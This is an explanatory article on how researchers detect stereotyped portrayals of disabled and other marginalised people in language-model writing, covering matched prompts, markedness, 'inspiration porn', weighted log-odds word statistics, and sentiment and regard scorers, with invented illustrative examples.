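# How language models write about disabled people and other marginalised groups

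## What counts as a difference in writing about people, and when is it a stereotype?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write stories, profiles, letters and summaries, many of them about people. When a prompt mentions that a person is disabled, old, Black, a woman or nonbinary, the wording of the answer tends to change. Some of these changes are harmless or even necessary, but others repeat old generalisations about the group, often flattering ones.

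The requests "Write two sentences about a lawyer named Dana Reyes" and "Write two sentences about a blind lawyer named Dana Reyes" differ only in the word "blind". The answers below are invented examples, not model output.

> *A lawyer:* Dana Reyes reads the contract twice, strikes out a clause and calls the other side before lunch. By four o'clock she has won better terms.

> *A blind lawyer:* Despite losing her sight as a child, Dana Reyes has never let blindness define her. With the help of her guide dog and her supportive colleagues, she has become an inspiring lawyer whose quiet courage reminds everyone in the office what is possible.

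Researchers call two such requests a matched pair, meaning two prompts or source texts that are identical except for the identity of the person. The text about the blind lawyer is 43 words long, and the text about the other lawyer is 25. The vocabulary shifts from contracts and clauses to courage and inspiration. The syntax shifts too. In the other lawyer's text, Dana is the subject of every verb, and the verbs name things that lawyers do. Both sentences about the blind lawyer open with an obstacle or a helper and mention Dana only afterwards. The content changes from the contract, the phone call and the better terms to a childhood, a dog and supportive colleagues, which were not in the request. Yet nothing in the blind lawyer's text is an insult, so a filter for offensive language would pass it.

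A single pair like this would prove nothing about a real model, because a model's output is partly random. A model first learns from a large collection of text to predict which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. Developers then add alignment training, which teaches it to follow instructions and avoid offensive output. To answer a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Sending the same prompt twice will therefore usually produce two different answers, and "inspiring" might occasionally appear in an answer about any lawyer.

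Researchers collect many answers about different groups and compare them. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three models for social media posts. They sent each of 36 prompts about a disabled person ten times and each of six prompts about "a person" sixty times, which gave 360 posts of each kind from every model. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) collected 90 descriptions per model for each of 15 combinations of race and gender. Large samples also help reveal the harm from stereotyping. According to *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021), a disparaging remark can hurt someone immediately, whereas the effects of stereotyped associations show more clearly across a whole distribution of texts.

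### Marked and unmarked people

English speakers use *lion* for the species and *lioness* only for the female. Linguists call *lioness* the marked term, because it carries an extra signal, and *lion* the unmarked one. Roman Jakobson and Nikolai Trubetzkoy developed the idea for sounds and grammar in the 1930s. In *Marked and unmarked*, Linda Waugh (1982) argued that a model based on meaning works better than one based on sounds, and extended the idea to oppositions such as male and female, white and black, hearing and deaf, sighted and blind.

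An unmarked term can be read in two ways, which Waugh calls zero-interpretation and minus-interpretation. *Lion* can mean an animal of either sex under zero-interpretation, or only a male under minus-interpretation. Similarly, "lawyer" can mean any lawyer, sighted or blind, or it can mean a sighted lawyer without anyone having decided so. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) quotes a parallel case from earlier work on language models, the phrase "women doctors", used as though being a doctor implied not being a woman.

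Cheng and colleagues link markedness to power. Members of dominant groups usually go without a label. American texts, for instance, tend to mention race only when the person is not white. But the default group depends on the setting, so at a school for deaf children, a hearing visitor is the one who gets labelled.

Experimenters therefore have to choose whether to label both groups or only the marginalised one. Cheng and colleagues label both, comparing "a white man" with "a Black woman". Bombieri and colleagues compare "a person with autism" with just "a person". Leaving one prompt unlabelled is closer to how people write, but the other prompt then contains an extra fact, and any writer given an extra fact will tend to use it. A writer asked for a story about a left-handed lawyer, for example, will probably make some use of the left-handedness.

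### Stereotypes, including the flattering ones

A stereotype is a trait that many people attribute to a group and apply to its members regardless of the individual. *How stereotypes are shared through language*, a psychology review by Beukeboom and Burgers (2019), treats stereotypes as beliefs and expectations about a group and distinguishes them from prejudice, which is a feeling about the group, usually a negative one. Cheng and colleagues define a stereotype more narrowly, as a trait that has a documented association with a group and also helps maintain an existing social hierarchy. "Lawyers are argumentative" is a stereotype under the broad definition and probably not under the narrow one. Under either definition, we can study the trait and its distribution in a language model's text without settling whether the model believes anything.

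The plainest form of stereotype is a general statement about a group. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) gives the example "Women can't drive in the rain", which uses a noun for the whole group, attributes a lasting inability to it, and gives no circumstances. "She is female and can't drive in the rain" is weaker because it concerns one person and puts her sex in an adjective. General statements are also hard to refute. Beukeboom and Burgers point out that a boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". They describe experiments in which preschool children and adults looked through a picture book about an invented people, the Zarpies. Participants given the sentence "Zarpies hate ice cream" were more likely to expect a new Zarpie to hate it too,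 and to think the dislike inborn, than those given "This Zarpie hates ice cream".

A profile of one named lawyer seldom contains a sentence like that, so the signs of a stereotype are subtler. According to the research that Beukeboom and Burgers review, people describe expected behaviour abstractly ("the woman is emotional") and unexpected behaviour concretely ("the man is crying"). They add explanations when someone departs from the stereotype. They also use negations. For example, a speaker who expects garbage collectors to be stupid will call a clever one "not stupid". The statement that Dana "has never let blindness define her" is also a negation, and it brings up a limitation that nobody had mentioned. These findings come from human speakers, mostly in experiments with isolated artificial sentences, so they suggest what to look for in a model's output but don't show that models write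 this way.

A positive stereotype is a flattering generalisation that still reduces a person to their group. Cheng and colleagues discuss the figure of the strong, resilient Black woman. They argue first that constant praise for resilience makes the conditions that require it look normal. Their second argument draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers expect one another's remarks to be relevant. If a writer mentions independence only when describing women, readers will infer that it is worth mentioning because women are assumed to be dependent. A compliment can still be accurate, since many people are resilient and describe themselves that way. It becomes a stereotype when the writer bases it on the person's group and would have said the same of any other member.

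Bombieri and colleagues add a possible cause, which they call overcompensation. In avoiding negative bias, a model may praise people so much that its descriptions of them become unrealistic.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of bias in summaries of care records, and both apply to the differences between Dana's two texts. Inclusion bias means that different facts are included depending on the person's group, as when the contract is dropped and the guide dog is added. Linguistic bias means that the same facts are worded differently, as when an ordinary working day becomes "quiet courage". Beukeboom and Burgers use "linguistic bias" for both, defining it as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice" that reflects how people think about social categories. Rickman's narrower usage is more useful for summaries, where a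 researcher can check each fact against the source. An invented story has no source, so it is harder to tell a new fact from a new wording.

### What the harm is

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines the two harms that most of this research studies. Representational harm occurs when someone refers to or depicts a person in a negative, stereotyped or otherwise unfair way because of their identity. Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of resources, opportunities or services, such as loans and jobs. Either can occur alone, as when a bank's software wrongly describes a customer as a poor risk but the bank still grants the loan. They can also occur together. Rickman worries that if a model's care summaries understate one group's health needs, staff may give that group less care.

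*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), from Microsoft Research, borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something and the effect of saying it. It treats stereotyping as the act and harm as the effect. A researcher who counts uses of the word "inspiring" is therefore measuring the act, and would need to ask readers to learn about its effect.

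### Disability, ableism and inspiration

The medical model defines disability as a defect in a person that treatment should correct. In the social model, disability arises when an impairment meets barriers that society has built or failed to remove. If a wheelchair user cannot get up a staircase, the problem is her spine under the medical model and the missing ramp under the social model. Writers who assume the medical model will tend to have the heroine overcome her body, while those who assume the social model might have her sue the building's owner. Ableism, as Bombieri and colleagues define it, is the system of values that makes non-disabled bodies the norm and the ideal. In linguistic terms, ableism makes these bodies unmarked.

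Disability activists use the term "inspiration porn" for presenting disabled people as inspiring merely for living their lives. The Australian comedian and journalist Stella Young made the best-known case against it in her 2014 talk *I'm not your inspiration, thank you very much*. According to the Victorian Government, she edited Ramp Up, the public broadcaster ABC's online platform for disabled people. In the talk, Young recalls that when she was 15 a neighbour wanted to nominate her for a community achievement award. Her parents objected that she hadn't achieved anything. She went to school, got good marks and watched a lot of television. Years later, twenty minutes into a lesson she was teaching on defamation law, a pupil asked when she would start her motivational speech.

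Young argues that posters of a child running on prosthetic legs, with a slogan such as "Your excuse is invalid", exist to make non-disabled viewers feel that their own lives could be worse. She chose the word "porn" because the posters use one group of people for the benefit of another. She also argues that such praise rests on low expectations, since people congratulate an adult for getting out of bed only if they expected her not to manage it. Her third objection is that the praise misplaces the difficulty. She points out that a good attitude has never turned stairs into a ramp, and while she grants that life as a disabled person is "somewhat difficult", she blames the stairs and missing captions more than the body.

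She wants people to value disabled people's genuine achievements, and says she learns from other disabled people all the time, for example that barbecue tongs are good for picking up dropped things. Her criticism therefore clearly applies to a text that praises a blind lawyer for having a job, but not to one that praises the lawyer for winning a hard case.

Young says "disabled people" on purpose. This is identity-first wording, as in "a blind woman". Person-first wording, as in "people with disabilities" or "a woman with epilepsy", names the person before the condition. Those who prefer it usually argue that a condition is only one fact about someone and should not define them. For Young, who follows the social model, "disabled" describes what society does to people, so there is no reason to put it after the noun. Bombieri and colleagues mostly use person-first wording and acknowledge that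 preferences vary.

Research on labels supports part of the case for person-first language. Beukeboom and Burgers report that listeners draw stronger stereotyped conclusions about "a Jew" than about someone "Jewish", which counts against "an epileptic" or "the blind". The finding doesn't favour either "a blind woman" or "a woman who is blind", since both avoid the group noun. Changing a label also has limited effect, because the new one tends to pick up the old associations and then needs replacing too. The choice of label can still introduce error into experiments. Bombieri and colleagues prompted their models with "a person with blindness", an unusual phrase in English, and a model might respond differently to "a blind person".

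### When a difference is apt

One standard of fairness leaves no room for apt differences. Rickman takes it from machine learning, where it goes by the name of counterfactual fairness: a program is fair to someone if its output would be the same in a world where only the person's gender, race or similar trait had changed. Applied to generated text, let *x* be everything in the prompt except identity, let *a* and *a′* be two identities, and let *y* be any possible answer. The condition is then:

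P(*y* | *a*, *x*) = P(*y* | *a′*, *x*) for every *y*

The condition compares probabilities because two single answers will differ anyway. It is reasonable for care notes with the gender swapped, and Rickman kept it reasonable by removing records that would not describe a comparable situation after the swap, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. The condition is harder to apply to blindness, because a blind lawyer may read contracts in braille or with a screen reader, and may cross the lobby with a cane. A model that met the condition exactly would have to leave out all these details or include them just as often for sighted lawyers.

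Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue against treating all groups identically. The US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a correct answer about it has to distinguish them. Calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. Their benchmark of 16,000 questions separates questions of fact from questions of value, and they score models on recognising both when groups call for different treatment and when they don't. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reuses only the value questions, because a wrong answer to a factual one may reflect missing knowledge. Dana's cane involves a question of fact, whether she would carry one into court, and a question of value, whether two sentences about her work should mention it.

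A difference suggests stereotyping when it is systematic, irrelevant to the task, and consistent with a known generalisation about the group. All three conditions must hold. If a model mentions a guide dog in one answer out of fifty, that is chance. If it mentions one in most answers about a blind lawyer's walk to court, the detail is frequent but relevant. The detail is harder to justify in most two-sentence summaries of her legal career, and if those summaries also use "inspiring" and "courage", they match the pattern Young described.

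Relevance is a matter of judgement, and reasonable people will disagree about particular words. The condition that there be a known generalisation is the easiest to abuse, because a determined reader can fit almost any word to some stereotype after seeing the results. Requiring evidence from outside the experiment, such as earlier research or the testimony of the people concerned, guards against this, though that evidence may hold for one country and not for another.

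A model would also pass the test easily if it never gave a disabled character a cane, a screen reader or trouble with an inaccessible building. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* lists erasing social groups as a representational harm separate from stereotyping, and detecting it means looking for apt differences that are missing.

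## How do researchers find the words that set one group's texts apart?

It's easy to notice "courage" and "inspiring" when comparing Dana's two profiles, but nobody can compare several thousand profiles that way. Readers who expect inspiration porn also tend to remember the texts that contain it and forget the others. Researchers therefore count words before they read the texts. Many use Marked Words, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Marked Personas*. This method finds the words that are significantly more frequent in texts about a marked group than in texts about the unmarked one.

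Researchers can instead decide in advance which words to look for. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), an audit of messages that models write for particular audiences, compares how often words from fixed lists of gender and age stereotypes occur in each group's messages. The results are easy to interpret, but unlike Marked Words, which needs no list, this method can only find stereotypes that are already listed. Word counts can also mislead. When Cheng and colleagues counted words from a published list of stereotypes about Black people, they found more of them in GPT-3.5's descriptions of white people than in its descriptions of Black people, partly because the model used "tall" and "athletic" for both.

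### From prompts to texts

Researchers first choose a group to study and a control set of texts to compare against. They then write several matched pairs of prompts, because the quirks of any single pair may affect the results. Cheng and colleagues varied the wording and length of their prompts and found that the top words did not differ significantly between them.

Two prompts meant to differ only in identity can easily differ in the task as well. Bombieri and colleagues asked for posts about "the experiences related to your disability" in one condition and "the experiences related to your status" in the other. These prompts produced a sixth of the posts in each condition, and any difference between those posts could come from the task as well as the identity.

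Researchers can hold more constant by giving the model a finished text to respond to. For *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models, all from 2024 or earlier, for feedback on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. They changed only a sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American." The essays were the same in every condition, so any difference in the feedback must come from that sentence or from chance.

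Wu and Ebling (2024), in *Investigating Ableism in LLMs through Multi-turn Conversation*, kept the person constant instead. They took 100 one-sentence biographies from Wikipedia, had ChatGPT replace the names, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini to expand each one to five sentences. Then they told the model that they had forgotten an important detail, for example that the person was deaf, and asked it to add this. The first version served as the control for the second, so nationality and occupation could not differ. But the second request requires the model to write about deafness. Wu and Ebling also did not test an unrelated detail, such as being left-handed, so some of the difference may come from adding any new fact to a finished biography.

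Next, the researcher collects many answers. Several of these studies set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to 1, so that the model draws words according to its unaltered probabilities. Tan and colleagues tested how many texts they needed by repeating their analysis with 100 essays, then 200, and so on. With 300 essays, about 90% of the top 20 words for a group were statistically significant, and with 600 all of them were. The number needed will differ for longer or shorter texts, but this finding is a reason for some caution about results based on the 90 descriptions per combined identity in *Marked Personas* and the 100 biographies per disability in Wu and Ebling.

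### Comparing the frequencies

The statistical methods come from political science. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, looked for the words that distinguished Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000, and showed how the obvious measures fail. Subtracting one party's raw count from the other's marked "the" and "of" as Republican words because Republicans spoke more. Subtracting proportions corrected for this difference in volume, but very common words still dominated both lists. Ratios favour rare words instead. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby", which seems a more informative word. If only one party used a word, the ratio was infinite.

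Some researchers still rank words by the raw difference between two groups' counts. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) does this for Llama 3.3's responses under a female and a male condition. "Dear" occurs 12 times in the female texts and once in the male texts, while "bring" occurs 21 and 10 times, so both words have a difference of 11. The twelvefold difference for "dear" is more striking than the roughly twofold one for "bring", but it depends on a single occurrence in the male texts.

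Monroe and colleagues recommend a measure that takes account of both the size of the ratio and how much data lies behind it. The odds of a word are its number of occurrences divided by the number of all other words. For one particular word, let *y*₁ be its count in the texts about blind people and *y*₂ its count in the control texts, and let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the total number of words in each set. Let α be the word's count in a prior, which is a sample representing ordinary usage, and α₀ the size of that sample. The difference in log-odds is:

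δ = ln[(*y*₁ + α) / (*n*₁ + α₀ − *y*₁ − α)] − ln[(*y*₂ + α) / (*n*₂ + α₀ − *y*₂ − α)]

The prior works roughly as if the researcher had added the same α₀ words of ordinary text to both sets. Statisticians call it a Dirichlet prior, after the probability distribution behind it. It prevents infinite values, and it pulls the estimate for a rare word towards zero. The uncertainty of δ depends mainly on how often the word occurs:

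σ² ≈ 1/(*y*₁ + α) + 1/(*y*₂ + α)

Researchers divide δ by its standard error σ to get the z-score. If the two groups really use a word equally often, z will lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so researchers usually keep the words with z above 1.96.

Suppose "despite" occurs 40 times in 10,000 words about blind people and 5 times in 10,000 words of control text, and the prior contains it twice in 1,000 words. Adding the prior's counts to each set gives odds of 42 to 10,958 in the texts about blind people and 7 to 10,993 in the control text. The odds ratio is about 6, and its natural logarithm is about 1.79. The variance of that logarithm is 1/42 + 1/7, or about 0.167, which makes the standard error 0.41 and z about 4.4. The table adds three more words from the same invented texts.

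| Word | Blind | Control | Prior (per 1,000 words) | δ | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| despite | 40 | 5 | 2 | 1.79 | 0.41 | 4.4 |
| remarkable | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| piano | 15 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.34 | 0.86 | 2.7 |
| lighthouse | 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.77 | 2.30 | 1.2 |

"Remarkable" is twice as common in the texts about blind people, but it occurs so few times that the difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't meet the cut-off. "Lighthouse" has the largest δ of all, but it doesn't meet the cut-off either, because three occurrences are very little evidence.

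The choice of prior affects the results more than most papers suggest. Monroe and colleagues took theirs from Senate speeches on all topics, and Cheng and colleagues from the other texts in their dataset. Wu and Ebling used all their control biographies. Tan and colleagues pooled the two sets under comparison, and *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), a study of caste and religion in generated stories, pools every story. If the researcher in the example uses the raw counts of her two sets as the prior (45 occurrences of "despite" in 20,000 words), z falls from 4.4 to 3.0. With a prior of 100,000 words that contains "despite" 200 times, the same rate as in her original prior, z is only 1.7, below the 1.96 threshold. Two studies that both report "z > 1.96" may therefore have used tests that differ greatly in strictness.

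A good prior also reduces the need to delete function words such as "the" and "of" beforehand. When Monroe and colleagues added their prior, "the", "not" and "of" dropped out of the top 20 Republican words, and "infant" and "brutal" were among the words that replaced them. They advise against using a list to delete function words, since that would also remove "her", which has political content in a debate on abortion. In texts about disability, a long enough list would remove "can" and "despite".

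### From the list to the sentences

Words like "blind" and "blindness" usually top the list for blind people because the prompt contained them. Wu and Ebling leave such words in their published lists, where readers can skip them, while other researchers filter them out. Words like "cane" and "braille" are harder to classify, since they don't name the identity but follow from it fairly directly. Deleting them makes subtler patterns easier to notice, but it also hides a model's habit of putting a cane in every story. Reporting them in a separate list keeps that habit visible.

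Researchers then have to read the words in context. Tan and colleagues first dropped words that belonged to the essay topics, such as "alien" and "principal". From the words that occurred at least 30 times and were significant for more than one model, they took the top 20. All three researchers then read these words in the feedback and agreed whether each concerned the content of the essay, the quality of the writing or the way the model addressed the student. They also listed the words that each group of students saw less often, which have strongly negative z-scores. For Dana, "contract" might be such a word, and its absence could matter as much as the presence of "courage".

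Bombieri and colleagues include only words from a lexicon of emotional associations in their main tables. They had GPT-4o-mini sort these words into at most ten themes, then corrected the results by hand. This makes long lists readable, but it reintroduces a fixed word list at a later stage, so the tables omit any word outside the lexicon, however high its z-score.

### Combined identities

Some stereotypes attach to a combination of groups, such as Black women, rather than to either group alone. For these, Cheng and colleagues compare the descriptions of Black women with all descriptions of white people and, separately, with all descriptions of men. They keep a word only if its z-score exceeds 1.96 in both comparisons. For a deaf woman, the equivalent comparisons would be with hearing people and with men.

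The rule removes words that reflect only gender or only race relative to the default, but the words it keeps aren't necessarily specific to the combination. Suppose a model used "coily" in half of its descriptions of Black people, whatever their gender, and never for anyone else. The word would easily pass the comparison with white people. It would probably pass the comparison with men too, because only one in five of the men in the dataset is Black. It would then count as a word for Black women, although the model used it just as often for Black men. A direct comparison with Black men would exclude the word, but the rule doesn't include one.

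### Two cross-checks

Cheng and colleagues, and later Wu and Ebling, compared their word lists with lists from two other techniques. One is the support vector machine (SVM), a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort items into classes. The researchers represent each text by the relative frequencies of its words, and the SVM weights each word by how strongly it indicates a group. The words with the largest weights form the list. Cheng and colleagues removed pronouns and explicit references to race and gender before using the SVM, but not before computing the z-scores. They trained the SVM on 80% of the descriptions and tested it on the rest. Even without those words, it identified the right group for 96% of GPT-4's descriptions and 92% of GPT-3.5's.

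Monroe and colleagues object that classifiers work in the wrong direction. They predict a senator's party from the senator's words, but the party is already known, and the question is how it affects the choice of words. The same objection applies when the researcher wrote the identity into the prompt. High accuracy isn't evidence of stereotyping either, because a classifier could recognise nearly every story about a blind lawyer from the word "cane".

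The other technique is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how different two distributions of words are. Let *p* be a word's share of one set of texts, *q* its share of the other, and *m* the average of the two. The word contributes the following amount, and the divergence is the sum over all words:

½ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

In the example, "despite" has shares of 0.004 and 0.0005 and contributes about 0.0011 bits, roughly thirty times as much as "remarkable". Both these contributions and the SVM's weights rank words but provide no cut-off. Of the three techniques, only the weighted log-odds includes a significance test.

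Both studies found considerable overlap between the three techniques' lists, which shows that the top words don't depend on one particular formula. The overlap is still limited evidence, because all three techniques start from the same texts, and a badly chosen control would distort all three lists in the same way.

### Phrases instead of single words

The phrase "overcame every obstacle" tells researchers much more than the word "obstacle" alone. But any particular phrase appears rarely, and its wording can vary. In *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026) address this by grouping similar phrases. They tried the method on Spanish-language stories about disability written by Llama 3.3.

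They first reduce each content word to its lemma, the form that a dictionary lists, so that "faced" and "faces" both become "face". Then they collect n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive words, and group those with the same set of lemmas, regardless of order. "Enfrentó varios obstáculos" (faced several obstacles) and "obstáculos que había enfrentado" (obstacles that she had faced) go in the same group. The group may be frequent enough to count even if neither phrase is on its own.

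For each group of phrases they compute a BiasScore. It builds on pointwise mutual information, which compares how often an expression occurs in one set of texts with how often it occurs overall. Subtracting the value for the control texts from the value for the texts of interest leaves a simple expression:

BiasScore = ln(share of the texts of interest / share of the control texts)

For "despite" in the invented example, this is ln(0.004/0.0005) = ln 8, or about 2.08, which is nearly the same as the log-odds difference without the prior. The measure has no standard error, so 8 occurrences against 1 would score the same as 40 against 5. To compensate, Desimone and Alonso Alemany require at least 40 occurrences for single words, 20 for phrases with two content words, 15 for three and 10 for four. They also discard anything with a score between −0.5 and 0.5. "Remarkable", at ln 2 or about 0.69,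 would pass the score filter, but its 9 occurrences would fall short of the minimum of 40.

They chose 0.5 by splitting their texts at random and measuring how much the scores varied when there was no real difference between the halves. This is a sensible way to measure chance, but 0.5 is only about one standard deviation of those scores. If they follow a bell curve, roughly a third of random scores lie beyond 0.5 in either direction. The usual cut-off of 1.96 standard deviations would be close to 1.

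The method differs most from others in its last step. Desimone and Alonso Alemany cut the stories about disabled characters into fragments of three sentences, with a word for the disability in the middle one. They score each fragment by adding up the BiasScores of its phrases, leaving out words that name the identity and counting only the longest phrase when one contains another. If a phrase never occurs in one of the two sets, its score would be infinite, so they use the largest finite score instead. Experts then read the highest-ranked fragments and judge whether they are harmful. This spares them from reading everything, and they see whole sentences rather than a list of words. However, they always know that the character is disabled, which may influence their judgement.

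The grouping has its own errors. Desimone and Alonso Alemany point out that it treats "determinación adecuada" (adequate determination) and "adecuado y la determinación" (adequate and the determination) as the same expression. The second probably joins the end of one phrase to the start of another, as in "the adequate support and the determination".

### How many words pass by chance?

If the two sets of texts contain 5,000 different words and the model writes about both groups in the same way, each word still has a 2.5% chance of a z-score above 1.96. About 125 words would pass as typical of texts about blind people, and another 125 as typical of the other texts. Someone looking for a pattern could probably find one among these words.

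The real number could be lower, because many words are too rare to reach the cut-off and a large prior pulls every z-score towards zero. It could also be higher, because the formula treats each occurrence of a word as independent, and in real texts words come in clusters. "Piano" passes in the table above with a z-score of 2.7, but all 15 occurrences might come from one story about a blind pianist. *Using Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics* (2022), which applied the same formula to survey answers, tested two remedies, counting a word only once per respondent and using the logarithm of each respondent's count. The logarithm worked better.

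Bombieri and colleagues don't mention correcting for the number of words tested. In their comparison of model-written posts with posts by disabled Reddit users, the significant words include "garden" (z-score 1.97) under the theme of community and belonging, and "August" (2.11) under work and career. Words this close to the cut-off may well be noise, although the words at the top of the same lists, with scores of 10 and more, certainly aren't.

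A common correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) uses in an audit of language models. The researcher first calculates each word's p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. She sorts the *m* words from smallest p-value to largest and finds the last position *k* at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × *k*/*m*. She keeps that word and all those before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the words she keeps should be false alarms. With 5,000 words, the threshold is 0.00001 for the first word and 0.00002 for the second. "Despite" has a p-value of about 0.000011, so it would narrowly fail if it had the smallest p-value and no other word passed, but would pass if at least one other word had a smaller p-value.

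*Beyond Third-Person Audits* applies the correction within each comparison but not across its nine subject domains and several models, and it treats patterns across domains as descriptive only. Tan and colleagues instead guard against chance by requiring a word to be significant in at least two models. For any two models, only about 6 words in 5,000 would pass both tests in the same direction by chance, roughly 3 for each group.

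Matched comparisons don't always find differences. When Rickman compared summaries of care records with only the gender swapped, Llama 3's summaries didn't differ on any measure, but those from Google's Gemma did.

### Compared with whom?

Desimone and Alonso Alemany's prompts include "Ana, una persona ciega" (a blind person) and, as the control, "Ana, una persona con anteojos" (a person wearing glasses). Both prompts contain a detail about Ana's eyes, so words that appear merely because the model had a detail to work with should roughly cancel out. But glasses have associations of their own, such as being studious. If the control stories are full of books, "book" will look like a word that the model uses less often because a character is blind. A control with no description avoids that problem, but then only the prompt about a blind person contains an extra detail. "A sighted person" is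 the exact opposite of "a blind person", but people rarely use the phrase unless blindness is already the topic.

Tan and colleagues took the 20 words most typical of feedback to students described as Black and calculated what share of all feedback they made up, excluding function words and topic words. The share was about 1.0% when the prompt didn't describe the student, 2.9% when it described the student as Black, and 1.4% when it described the student as White. Part of the rise for Black students comes from how the researchers selected the words, which had to be common in that feedback. Selection can't explain the rise for White students, because the words also had to be less common in feedback to White students. That rise suggests that mentioning any race brings out some of this vocabulary, which a researcher with only a White control group would not discover.

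The words that set a group apart also depend on the writing task. Half of the essays were about community service and half about a rock formation on Mars. When Tan and colleagues analysed the two halves separately, the top words for achievement, motivation and learning needs overlapped by 63–72%, but those for race and gender overlapped by only 24–38%. Many of the words that failed to match were near-synonyms, so the themes were more consistent across tasks than these figures suggest. Still, a list from one task is a poor predictor of the exact words in another.

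### What the counts leave out

A z-score depends on the amount of text as well as the size of the difference. If a word appeared 4,000 times per million words in one group's texts and 3,800 times per million in the other's, with a million words for each group, its z-score would be about 2.3. No reader would notice a difference of 5%, so it is better to report the ratio too.

Word counts also don't capture what a sentence means. "Despite her blindness, Dana won the case" and "Despite the judge's impatience, Dana won the case" each add one to the count for "despite", but only the first treats blindness as a reason to expect failure. "Dana hated being called inspiring" counts as a use of "inspiring", even though she rejects the label. Counting phrases helps with some of these cases, but many become clear only when somebody reads the sentence.

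A word that passes every test is systematic, but statistics cannot show whether it is relevant to the task or matches a known generalisation about the group. In stories about a blind lawyer's walk to court, "cane" and "despite" might have the same z-score, although a cane is relevant to the walk and "despite" may fit Stella Young's complaint about low expectations. Monroe and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own field. Their formula can rank words by party, but it gives no clear cutoff for which words matter.

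## Can sentiment scores and AI graders recognise a stereotyped portrayal?

Word counts have to be checked by reading the sentences behind them, but a large comparison can produce tens of thousands of texts, so many researchers use a second program to score each one. Some of these programs measure whether the wording is positive or negative, others estimate how a text makes its subject look, and the newest are language models that follow written instructions. They are fast and inexpensive, but most are designed to detect negativity, so they can miss stereotypes about disabled people, which are often compliments.

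### Word lists

Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, published a scorer for social media posts that works from a list of about 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons. Ten people rated each entry from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and the average became its value. "Good" is worth 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. VADER adds up the values in a text after adjusting them by a few rules. Exclamation marks, capital letters and words like "extremely" strengthen a value, and a negation among the three preceding words reverses it. The word "but" halves the values before it and raises those after it by half. The software then converts the total *x* into a score between −1 and 1:

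score = *x* / √(*x*² + 15)

Anything above 0.05 counts as positive and anything below −0.05 as negative. Suppose a model wrote these two sentences, which are invented:

> Dana Reyes comes to work every morning with great courage, and that is a good lesson for all of us.

> The court's website is horrible to use with a screen reader.

In the first sentence, "great" and "good" alone add up to 5.0, for a score of 0.79. "Courage" would raise it further, since AFINN, a similar word list, scores it +2. The second sentence scores −0.54 because of "horrible". A researcher who took higher scores to mean fairer treatment would rate the sentence that praises Dana for turning up to work as fairer than the one that blames the website.

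The rule for "but" has a similar effect. "Dana Reyes is a great lawyer" scores 0.62, while "Dana Reyes cannot see, but she is a great lawyer" scores 0.77. The "but" in the second sentence presents her success as a surprise, and it also raises the sentence's VADER score.

VADER is still a reasonable tool for its original purpose. On 4,200 tweets, its scores correlated at 0.88 with the average judgement of 20 people, about as well as a single person's ratings did. But it measures the tone of the wording, so a patronising sentence can score well if its tone is pleasant.

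The conclusion drawn from a sentiment score also depends on the control group. Bombieri and colleagues found that model-written posts about disability were more positive than disabled people's own posts, but more negative in tone than model-written posts about people in general. A developer who raised the sentiment of the disability posts to match the general ones would move them even further from how disabled people write.

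### Regard and other trained classifiers

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring regard, meaning how a text makes readers see a person or group. One of their examples, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", has positive sentiment but negative regard for XYZ. Another, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone", has negative sentiment but positive regard for XYZ.

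To automate the measure, they asked three people to label each of 360 sentences written by two early language models. They kept the 302 sentences that had a clear positive, neutral or negative label, and used 212 of them to train a classifier on top of BERT, a language model from 2018. The classifier labelled nearly 80% of the 30 test sentences correctly. The training sentences were about men and women, Black and white people, and gay and straight people, and none were about disability.

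Regard scores detect insults that sentiment scores miss, but they probably wouldn't flag the sentence about Dana's courage, because it does make readers think well of her. Stella Young objected to the low expectations behind such praise, and a scale from negative to positive doesn't measure those expectations.

Other classifiers learn sentiment from large collections of labelled text. SiEBERT, for example, learned from 15 sets of reviews and social media posts, and labels each sentence positive or negative. Before using these tools on care summaries, Rickman tested three of them on the gender-swapped care records. SiEBERT and regard gave both versions similar scores. The third tool, a classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, gave the two versions significantly different scores, so Rickman dropped it. If it had stayed in the study, its own bias would have looked like bias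 in the summaries.

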